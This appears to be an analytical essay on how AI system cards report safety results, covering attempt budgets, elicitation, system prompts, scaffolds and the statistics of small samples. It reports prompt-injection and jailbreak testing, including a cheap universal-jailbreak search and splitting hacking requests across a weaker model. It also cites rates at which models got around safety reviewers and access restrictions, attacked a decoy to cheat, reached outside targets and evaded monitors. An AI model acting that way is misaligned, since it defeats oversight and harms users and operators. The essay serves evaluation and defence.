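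Gray Swan discovered that, for some recent Claude models, runs labeled "without thinking" in previous cards had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. Comparing those runs with the "with thinking" runs therefore couldn't show whether reasoning helps against prompt injection, since both used it. The September card has the corrected results.

### Attacks that nobody included

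Tables of this kind cover only the attacks someone thought to include. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a test it had commissioned of 72 prompt injection scenarios found a 0.00% success rate against Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported a targeted attack that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

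Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs, the company that ran the commissioned test, tried each scenario ten times and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't have trained its models on them. But the testers had refined their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and tailored none of them to Opus 5 or auto mode, so the test measured how well attacks developed on an older model work on a newer one. Real attackers can practice on the current product, and the test didn't measure how often they would succeed.

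The later figure needs at least as much caution. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three successes in five runs for the main version of the attack, and three in five and four in five for two versions of another attack. Fifteen runs of attacks designed for one target aren't an estimate of how often ordinary users will come to harm, but they are enough to show that the 0.00% result applies to those 72 scenarios and not to prompt injection in general. Repeating the same scenarios a thousand times each would have made the zero more precise but wouldn't have helped anyone find the new attack.

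The commissioned test was still useful for comparing products. The same 720 attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Codex's own automatic review switched on. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that review, which could change the result.

The model card proposal lists relevant factors separately from tested ones, and doing the same for attacks would partly address this problem. A developer could name the broad families of attack it considered relevant and mark those it hadn't tested, such as attacks tailored to the current product. Readers would then know which attacks a reported zero covered. The list might give attackers ideas, but broad family names would reveal little.

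According to Cisco (2026), NIST's risk management framework and the EU's AI Act both call for adversarial testing, but neither yet specifies how developers should break down the results by attack strategy.

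## Results by attempts, elicitation effort and safeguards

The success rate for one type of attack on one surface still depends on the number of attempts, the effort put into elicitation, and the safeguards in place. An attacker is usually more likely to succeed with 15 tries than with one. A model with six hours and a full set of tools may manage a task that it would fail in two hours without tools. The same model can respond quite differently once a company adds a system prompt or builds it into a larger product.

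### One try or fifteen

The attempt budget, written k, is the number of tries an attacker gets before testers score the result. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − p, and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 2%, an attacker with 15 tries has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

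This works for a single scenario. System cards mostly report averages over many scenarios, though, and an average can't simply go into the formula. Suppose a test has ten scenarios. In one of them, each try succeeds 20% of the time, and in the other nine the attack never works. The average rate is again 2%, but repeated tries have a very different effect:

| Tries | Every scenario at 2% | One scenario at 20%, nine at 0% |
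|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| 15 | 26.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

The last column can never pass 10%, because nine of the scenarios are safe however often the attacker tries. The correct method is to apply the formula to each scenario and then average the results. Applying it to the average rate gives too high a figure whenever the scenarios differ, because each increase in p adds less to the chance of a break than the one before. (Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.)

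The success rate for single attempts therefore doesn't determine the rate over many attempts. Gray Swan's tracker puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds against Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons at 5.7%. With 15 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 5.7%, if the attacks that work always work and the rest never do, to 59%, if every request is equally vulnerable. Narrowing this range requires results for a second number of attempts.

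Anthropic's coding tests show how far the formula's predictions can be from real results. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic published the share of tries that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded. The table compares that number, for the older version of Shade, with the number the formula predicts from the average success rate.

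| | Successful tries | Broken scenarios, predicted | Broken scenarios, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with injection probes | 0.39% | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

In nine scenarios, all 200 tries against Fable 5.1 failed, even though almost one try in ten succeeded overall. The comparison between models also depends on whether we count successful tries or scenarios with at least one success. About 3.5 times as many tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but the attacker succeeded at least once in only four more scenarios.

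Safeguards can greatly reduce the share of attempts that succeed without reducing the number of scenarios an attacker eventually breaks. Against the newer version of Shade, Anthropic's probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios, because an attacker with 200 attempts can fail four times out of five and still succeed. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get so many attempts, since repeated attempts make detection more likely.

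The better measure depends on the attacker. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. They get one try at each victim, so the share of successful tries predicts how many victims they will reach. For an attacker who wants one company's files and can keep sending new emails, the number of broken scenarios is more useful.

Real tries are often not independent, either. A person who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first, so the formula can also give too low a figure. Repeating an identical prompt adds very little if the model answers almost the same way each time.

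### Results at several budgets

Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection is the main test in current cards with results for different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan built it from its public contests, in partnership with CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. The version in Anthropic's card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios where the attacker tries to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment.

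| | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Opus 5's rate would reach 5.8% at 15 tries and keep climbing towards 100% with more. Its published figures are closer to a pattern in which tries succeed 3% of the time in about one scenario in eight and never in the others. The rate would then level off at around 12%. Fifteen tries are too few to tell where the rate would settle, and a result at 100 tries would be much more informative.

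Even the 15-try figure averages over surfaces. Fable 5.1's 1.0% consists of 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

OpenAI reports results on 1,810 attacks from the same Gray Swan contests. The estimated chance of a break within 15 tries fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but much smaller than the 18-fold drop in failures on OpenAI's own injection tests. The difference in the number of tries probably explains little of this gap. If all the scenarios were equally weak, the single-try rates would be 2.1% and 0.6%, which still differ by a factor of only 3.5. A more likely reason is that Astra had trained against the attacker in OpenAI's own tests, whereas people wrote the attacks for the contests.

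Astra's 8.5% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% are more comparable than most such results because the two sets of attacks are nearly the same size and come from the same period, but the models had different protections. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models had their usual filters against hacking and biology requests but none of Anthropic's protections against injection. That difference should favor Astra, if anything. Gray Swan's contests can also make some models look worse, because contestants tailor their attacks to their targets. Anthropic's card leaves out the models that were targets in the contests.

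For jailbreaks, OpenAI plots a full curve of the model's success rate against the number of attempts, n, by adaptive attackers. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, so the curve cannot rise as n grows. OpenAI notes that the test is especially hard when n is large.

If such a curve levels off, there are probably some requests on which this attacker can't succeed, whatever it tries. If the curve keeps falling, a more patient attacker will probably succeed. In the ten-scenario example above, the model's success rate would level off at 90%. If every scenario instead had a 2% chance of failure on each try, the rate would be down to 13% after 100 tries and still falling. The test leaves out OpenAI's safeguards, so the curve doesn't show how an attacker would fare against ChatGPT.

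### The price of a break

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models by the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a *universal* jailbreak. FAR.AI defines this as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. To search for such attacks, it split known jailbreaks into their building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. The cost estimates assume an attacker uses the same software.

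Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

As a simple model, suppose each candidate attack costs c dollars to test and a share q of the candidates are universal. An attacker then needs to test 1/q candidates on average to find a universal one, at an expected cost of c/q. A single price makes models easy to compare, and a policymaker will understand "$58" faster than an attack success rate at k = 15. But a developer could double the price of a break by doubling what it charges for the model, without making the model any safer.

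The figures are probably too high as estimates of what a determined expert would spend. They are based on an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also deliberately left some attacks out of the test. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find, and someone with a single harmful question doesn't need one.

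FAR.AI placed GPT-5.6 Sol among the two strongest models, but in OpenAI's test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, the model refused only 6% of the attacks in the "high risk" biology category. These results can both be right, because OpenAI's test left out the safeguards and used prompts designed to beat earlier GPT models, whereas FAR.AI set out to rank models' safeguards and ran the same attacks on all four. A buyer who saw only one result would get a badly incomplete picture of the product.

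Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. The testers never got a working attack on a target from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by asking it for harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. A count of requests to Fable 5.1 doesn't include the work of that second model. Anthropic also runs its own automated attacker, which can make up to 400 calls to the model, sees which ones the safeguards block, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Against this attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

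### Effort in tests of ability

Developers also test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. A high score is good evidence of ability, however the testers got it, but a low score may mean only that they didn't put enough work into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the card reports how much elicitation the testers did.

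One simple form of elicitation is telling the model to keep going. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in attacking V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic ran each of the benchmark's 41 tasks in two ways, with up to 300 turns per run. In one, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, it received an automatic reminder to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 of the 16 possible flags without reminders and 12.61 with them, an improvement of about 7%. Anthropic also counted 222 complete attacks in 410 runs, but that figure pools the two versions, so readers can't tell how many the reminders produced.

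Results also depend on how much time the model has. In ExploitGym, a model must turn each of 869 known flaws in real software into an attack that reads a secret file. Anthropic charts the number of successes with limits of two and six hours per task. Two limits give only a rough picture, but comparing them shows whether more time helps. If the six-hour figure is much higher, the model was still making progress at two hours, and an attacker with a week might do better still. One weakness of the test is that Mythos 5.1 itself judged whether its attacks had used the intended flaw.

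Refusals can also hide ability. If a model declines to plan a disinformation campaign, its score of zero doesn't show how well it would do after a jailbreak. Developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which have little or no training to refuse. Anthropic had such a version of Mythos 5.1 run two simulated influence campaigns, one to discourage voters and one to inflame social divisions. Each ran eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. The released version, which ordinary users get, refused to take part at all. Anthropic doesn't think the scores prove that the model could manipulate real people, because the targets were simulated and the scores were close to the test's maximum.

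Many models can also spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. OpenAI quotes several of its results on misbehavior at the maximum setting:

| At maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy that would have let it cheat on a hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

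These rates may not apply at lower reasoning settings, because longer reasoning gives a model more time both to find a way around a barrier and to conclude that it shouldn't.

Apollo Research's tests of Astra at two effort settings show why comparisons need to hold effort constant. The possibility of being in a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest setting and 50.6% at the highest. For the older GPT-5.5, it came up in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting, 13.4 points below Astra at the same setting. Comparing GPT-5.5's figure with Astra's at the highest setting would have widened the gap to 22.9 points. Apollo tested for three days and gave this short period as one reason not to read much into the low rates of misbehavior it found.

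OpenAI's monitoring tests give the most detailed breakdown by amount of reasoning. A second model reads the first one's written reasoning and tries to detect what the first one did. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, but the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. The gap was especially large at medium effort, because Astra wrote much less than Sol and sometimes almost nothing. Reporting only the result at maximum effort would have understated the problem at medium effort.

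In its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic pools runs with and without extended reasoning for models that let users choose either setting. Fable 5.1 always reasons, so its results include only runs with reasoning, while Opus 5's combine both kinds. Some of the gap between their harmless-response rates may therefore come from this difference in settings. The same is true of the test in which the models could refuse harmful computer tasks.

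Pooling results with and without reasoning is reasonable if they are similar, but sometimes they aren't. In computer use, Shade's injections succeeded 0.18% of the time against Opus 5 with reasoning and 3.57% without it. Anthropic reports these rates separately. A simple average would be 1.9%, about ten times the rate for users with reasoning on and half the rate for users with it off. Reasoning doesn't always help. In coding, the newer Shade succeeded slightly more often against Opus 5 with reasoning (90.93%) than without it (84.94%).

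More reasoning effort can lower a model's score on a test of dangerous ability. In LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor catching it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on, assuming that it always draws out more ability, would have missed the more worrying result.

### Which cards state the effort

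Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon has three sections headed "Elicitation", in the overview of its severe-risk tests, the cybersecurity chapter and the chapter on harmful manipulation. Each is about a page or less. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has no section with that heading but has one on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. These problems are closely related to elicitation, since a model that recognizes a test and holds back will score too low even if the testers are skilled.

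Elicitation got less attention in many of the 2025 cards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, compared what eight companies disclosed about their tests. The table shows whether the institute listed an elicitation setup among the details for each kind of risk.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
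| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | No | Test environment only | No tests mentioned |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | No | No | No tests mentioned |
| R1 (DeepSeek), GLM-4.6 (Z.ai), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | No tests mentioned | No tests mentioned | No tests mentioned |

A "yes" means only that the company described something. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests on AI research, Google DeepMind used another organization's standard software "with minimal adjustment". This disclosure is useful because readers can tell that the model might have done better if the team had adapted the software more. For Grok 4's biology tests, by contrast, readers have scores on named benchmarks but can't judge how much higher they might have been with more effort.

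The best recent cards vary a good deal from one test to the next:

| Test | Effort reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's adaptive jailbreaks, Astra | A curve over attempt budgets |
| Gray Swan's injections, Fable 5.1 and Astra | 1, 10 and 15 tries |
| ExploitGym, Mythos 5.1 | Two hours and six hours |
| ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 | With and without reminders to continue |
| Shade's injections, Fable 5.1 | 200 tries only, with successes counted by try and by scenario |
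| Anthropic's automated attacks on hacking safeguards, Fable 5.1 | Up to 400 calls only |

Only the first is a full curve. A single point is still much better than a rate with no budget, and the two counts for Shade partly make up for what a single budget leaves out.

### The same model in different products

Companies that build products on another developer's model usually reach it through an API, a connection for other people's software, and write their own system prompts. Anthropic therefore tests its models through the API with no system prompt and again with the prompt from claude.ai. The table gives the share of long conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. The first figure in each cell is for the API and the second is for claude.ai.

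| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% → 94% | 69% → 90% | 63% → 90% | 58% → 100% |
| Child safety | 84% → 100% | 86% → 99% | 88% → 96% | 88% → 98% |
| Election integrity | 90% → 88% | 91% → 91% | 91% → 87% | 88% → 93% |

The prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate in conversations about suicide and self-harm from 40% to 6%, but it made little or no difference on elections.

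The order of the models also changes. On self-harm, Fable 5 had the lowest rate of the four through the API and the highest on claude.ai. The margins of error are as wide as 14 points either way, so the exact order may be due to chance. But a company that picks a model by its claude.ai score and then writes its own prompt has little reason to expect the same result.

Before the launch, Anthropic added language to the claude.ai prompt that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective. Anthropic encourages other developers to add similar protections. A startup that builds a companionship app without them would start closer to the 60%. Neither figure includes the probes and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so even the 94% doesn't measure the complete product.

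xAI made a similar split for Grok 4 in 2025, with separate results for the API and the website. When xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt, the model reasoned about the policy explicitly and refused far more harmful requests. It also became more precise about which requests to refuse. This is a better outcome than a simple rise in refusals, which could have come at the cost of harmless requests.

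The wording of a single task can affect results so much that a figure means little without the instructions used. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

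A safeguard's side effects can also vary between tests. In Shade's coding tests, every successful injection against Fable 5.1 came through a request that its hacking filter had passed to Opus 4.8. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the same arrangement did not visibly make attacks more successful. They succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Whether the filter makes injections more dangerous therefore depends on the attacker, and neither test is enough to judge this alone.

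### The same questions in different scaffolds

Companies often put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up a task, supplies tools or has the model check its own work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models keep the same safety scores inside a scaffold. Gringras gave six models from early 2026 the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The questions came from tests of social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses).

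In the first scaffold, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In another, a second copy of the model criticized the first copy's answer. Neither changed the overall safety rate by more than one percentage point. The last scaffold, map-reduce, had the model split each question into parts, answer them separately and combine the answers. It lowered the overall safety rate by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

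The effect of map-reduce varied greatly by test and by model. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the rate fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 37.8 points, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 24.7 and GPT-5.2 lost 23.9. The other three models must have lost about ten points on average. The table shows the percentage-point changes across all tests and on sycophancy alone.

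| Change with map-reduce | All tests | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All models | −7.3 | +0.4 |

The overall change on sycophancy is close to zero because map-reduce made Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so.

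Only part of the apparent drop in safety seems to be real. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when a model split one up, it nearly always dropped the answer options. Gringras logged the messages inside the scaffold and found option markers in 75 of 150 questions before the split, but in only 8 of the 423 messages sent to the workers, the copies of the model that answered the parts. The workers were therefore mostly answering open-ended questions, and the final step had to match their answers to options the workers had not seen.

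To check this, Gringras gave the answer options back to the workers on 200 questions. That recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Much of the drop for those four models therefore came from the scaffold withholding the options. The result still matters in practice, because a company that used this scaffold would get the worse answers whatever their cause.

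Changing the format affects scores even without map-reduce. In a smaller experiment, the models gave non-sycophantic answers to 33.7% of questions in multiple-choice form and 53.3% of the same questions in open-ended form. An AI judge scored the open-ended answers while simple software scored the others, so part of this gap may come from the scoring. Most people don't ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so there is reason for caution about any card that relies on such tests.

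The scaffold with a critic made the model much less accurate on some questions in BBQ, the bias test that Anthropic also uses, though it looked harmless overall. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the text contained the answer, while rising from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions with no evidence either way. A critic looking for bias probably pushes the model to say that it can't tell, even when it can.

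One limit of the study is that Gringras built much of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. He also used simple scaffolds of his own, and results from commercial scaffolds may well differ. In a trial with 50 BBQ questions and DeepSeek V3.2, his map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, let the workers see the original question and lowered accuracy by 4 points. Two products could therefore both be accurately described as using DeepSeek V3.2 with map-reduce and still differ this much in accuracy.

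## How small samples limit a breakdown

Gringras's trial had 50 questions, so a 28-point drop meant 14 more wrong answers and a 4-point drop meant two. Chance could easily explain two more wrong answers but is unlikely to explain 14. Breakdowns often produce samples this small because each new factor divides the same test into smaller cells. Splitting a test of 5,600 prompts by 16 policy areas and seven languages makes 112 cells, with an average of only 50 prompts in each.

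### What a perfect score allows

Suppose a model passes all 50 prompts in a cell. If its true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of 50 passes in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

A model with a failure rate above 5.8% would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. The perfect score the testers saw is compatible with any lower rate.

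If none of n prompts produces a failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate, p, is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Zero failures in 50 prompts is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 prompts with no failures.

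Claude Fable 5 got a perfect score on the test of long claude.ai conversations about suicide and self-harm. The margins of error Anthropic gave for the other models suggest that some of them were tested on about 50 conversations. If Fable 5 was too, its true failure rate could be as high as 6%, and Fable 5.1's score of 94% would mean it failed only three more conversations.

### How many prompts a comparison takes

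Comparing two rates takes far more data. Suppose a developer wants to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 4%, either in two cells or in the same cell for two models. The standard formula for the number of prompts on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For rates of 1% and 4%, n is about 420, so filling all 112 cells would take about 47,000 prompts. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so smaller gaps need many more prompts. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per cell, or nearly 260,000 in all.

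When failures are rare, even a very large test yields few to break down by category. In its simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI found 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. But OpenAI tracks 11 categories of misbehavior, so Astra had about three serious flags per category on average. A count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from under one to almost nine.

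These calculations also assume that the results are independent, but repeated attempts at the same prompt are not. Claude Mythos 5.1's 90.3% refusal rate for malicious coding requests comes from 610 attempts at only 61 prompts. If every attempt counted as new evidence, the margin would be about ±2.3 points. If the model always responded the same way to the same prompt, there would be only 61 distinct results, and the margin would be about ±7.4 points. The true margin is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic's test of prompt injection in computer use had 2,800 attempts but only 14 scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of the 14, so the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker could succeed might be anywhere from 4% to 40%.

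### False alarms and the worst cell

A developer that compares two identical models in 112 cells at a 5% significance level should expect 112 × 0.05 = 5.6 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. Standard tests raise somewhat fewer false alarms when each cell has very few failures, because counts are whole numbers. A significant regression in Korean requests about fraud therefore means little unless the card also includes the number of comparisons the developer made.

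The worst cell in a table also tends to look worse than it is, because choosing the highest rate favors cells that had bad luck. Imagine a model whose true failure rate is exactly 4% in all 112 cells, with 50 prompts in each. On average, about 15 cells will have no failures, while the worst will have about six, a rate of 12%. These differences are due entirely to chance, but a reader would naturally conclude that the model has a serious weakness in one place and none in 15 others.

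Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common ways to summarize gaps between groups all have this fault, including the difference between the best group and the worst. The summaries come out too large on average, and the error is greatest when some groups are small. For the variance, they give an exact formula:

expected variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average sampling variance

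In the example, the true rates are all the same, but sampling variance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance removes the error. Lum and colleagues then make a second correction, because repeatedly resampling the data, the usual way to calculate an interval, adds its own noise. When they tried their method on a common benchmark of people's incomes, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant gaps between groups, but the corrected one did not.

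### When the mix of prompts changes

A total can also mislead when there is plenty of data. Suppose a developer tests an old model mostly on plain requests, then adds many more jailbreaks before testing the new one:

| Failures | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old test | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
| New model, new test | 5 of 500 (1%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) |

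The new model is better on both kinds of prompt, but its overall failure rate is more than twice as high. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses in the total. It happens here because jailbreaks make up half of the new test but a tenth of the old one. The old model would have failed 16% of the time on the new test. More prompts wouldn't help, since the problem is that the two tests contain different proportions of each kind.

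Running both models on the same prompts prevents this kind of reversal, unless something else sorts the prompts differently for each model. In the older Shade coding test, Anthropic's filter for hacking requests sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests and 57% of Claude Opus 5's to Opus 4.8. Injections succeeded 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes almost the entire gap to the filter's different rates.

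But those shares explain only part of the gap. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests the filter diverted from Fable 5.1. If they had succeeded as often on the requests diverted from Opus 5, that model's overall rate would have been at least 5.6%, twice the published figure. The filter probably diverted different kinds of requests from the two models, as well as different numbers. A table of success rates for each model that answered would have let readers check this.

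### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to report a confidence interval for every cell, which takes only extra space. Mitchell and colleagues asked for these intervals where possible. The usual formula, ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for safety results. At 0% or 100% it gives a margin of zero, so 50 passes out of 50 would wrongly suggest that the model never fails. Near those limits, the interval can extend below 0% or above 100%. The Wilson interval, which has a slightly longer formula, avoids both problems.

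A developer can also set a minimum cell size and leave smaller cells blank. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required at least 100 examples per group, which left some combinations of characteristics with no result. This keeps unreliable figures out of the breakdown, but it also omits results for the rarest groups, which are often the ones a breakdown is meant to help. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can further marginalize them. I expect the same would happen to languages with few speakers.

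Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 112 cells, a difference counts only if its p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large when there is no real difference, is below 0.045%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5%. But with 420 prompts per cell, the chance of detecting a real rise from 1% to 4% falls from 80% to about 24%. Getting back to 80% would take about 1,020 prompts per cell, or about 114,000 in all.

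That is a poor trade for a safety test, where a missed weakness usually does more harm than a false alarm. It is better to treat the breakdown as exploratory, in Barocas and colleagues' sense, and retest the suspicious cells with new prompts. Retesting ten cells with 420 new prompts each takes 4,200 prompts. Only about one false alarm in 20 would recur by chance, and the new rates wouldn't have the worst-cell bias, because nobody chose the cells by looking at the new results.

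Regression can extract more information from the data a developer already has. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on hospital records of people with diabetes. Of the 5,000 patients in the test sample, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Sorting the sample by gender, age and race or ethnicity gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people.

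The usual method estimates each group's rate from its own members alone. Herlihy and colleagues instead fit one model to all the groups:

estimated rate = overall level + effects of gender, age and race + an adjustment for this exact group

The model could also include background facts about the patients, such as earlier hospital visits. Each effect in the model adds a penalty, so the model adjusts for one exact group only when the data strongly support it. Large groups count for more in the fit because their measured rates are more reliable. With no penalty, the method returns each group's measured rate, and with a very large one it returns a single average for everybody. Herlihy and colleagues choose the penalty size by checking which one best predicts data held back from the fit.

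The estimates were considerably more accurate than the ordinary rates, especially for small groups. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would ordinarily take about 56% more data, so the gain is useful but far too small to make up for the difference between a group of six patients and one of 420.

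In a safety test, the same method would estimate the failure rate for weapons requests in Hindi partly from other Hindi requests and partly from weapons requests in other languages. This biases the estimate somewhat toward the expected pattern. In the invented English and Hindi example, adding the effects of language and jailbreaks would predict a failure rate of 9% for adversarial Hindi prompts, but the actual rate was 40%. Twenty failures in 50 prompts would probably be enough evidence to outweigh the prediction. With only two failures in five, the estimate might stay too close to the prediction and hide the weakness that a breakdown is supposed to find.

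Finally, a developer can put more prompts where failure matters most. If three of the 16 policy areas are especially dangerous, the developer can give 420 prompts to each of their 21 cells and 50 to each of the other 91. This takes about 13,400 prompts, compared with 47,000 if every cell gets 420. The developer then has to reweight the results before calculating any overall rate, since the dangerous areas would otherwise dominate it. The extra prompts are the hardest to write, because few people know enough about both a subject like biological weapons and a language like Hindi.

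### Margins in current cards

Anthropic reports margins of error for most of its tests of harmful requests. They are as wide as ±14 points for the self-harm conversations, where Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 54%. Anthropic reasonably calls these scores comparable, since telling them apart would take more than 1,000 conversations per model. But about 50 conversations are enough to show that Fable 5.1's score rises from 60% to 94% with the claude.ai system prompt.

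The card omits margins of error where readers may need them most. Mythos 5.1 failed once on 300 harmful election requests, and the card gives its score as 99.67% ± 0.66%, a range that extends past 100%. The Wilson interval would put the failure rate between 0.06% and 1.9%. Four other models scored 100%, and the card gives no margin for those scores, though by the rule of three each model could fail up to 1% of the time. The tables for malicious coding requests, social bias and Shade's prompt injections have no margins either. Anthropic also bolds the best score in each column and notes that this ignores the margin of error, so the bold type often marks a lead that could easily be due to chance.

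Fable 5.1's overall harmless-response rate through the API has a puzzling margin of ±0.73 points, more than three times Fable 5's ±0.21. If these are ordinary 95% margins, Fable 5.1's corresponds to only about 3,600 responses, but its separate results for child safety, self-harm and disordered eating imply about 5,700 in total. Anthropic may have calculated the overall margin differently, or one of the figures may be wrong. Printing the number of responses next to each rate would help readers tell which.

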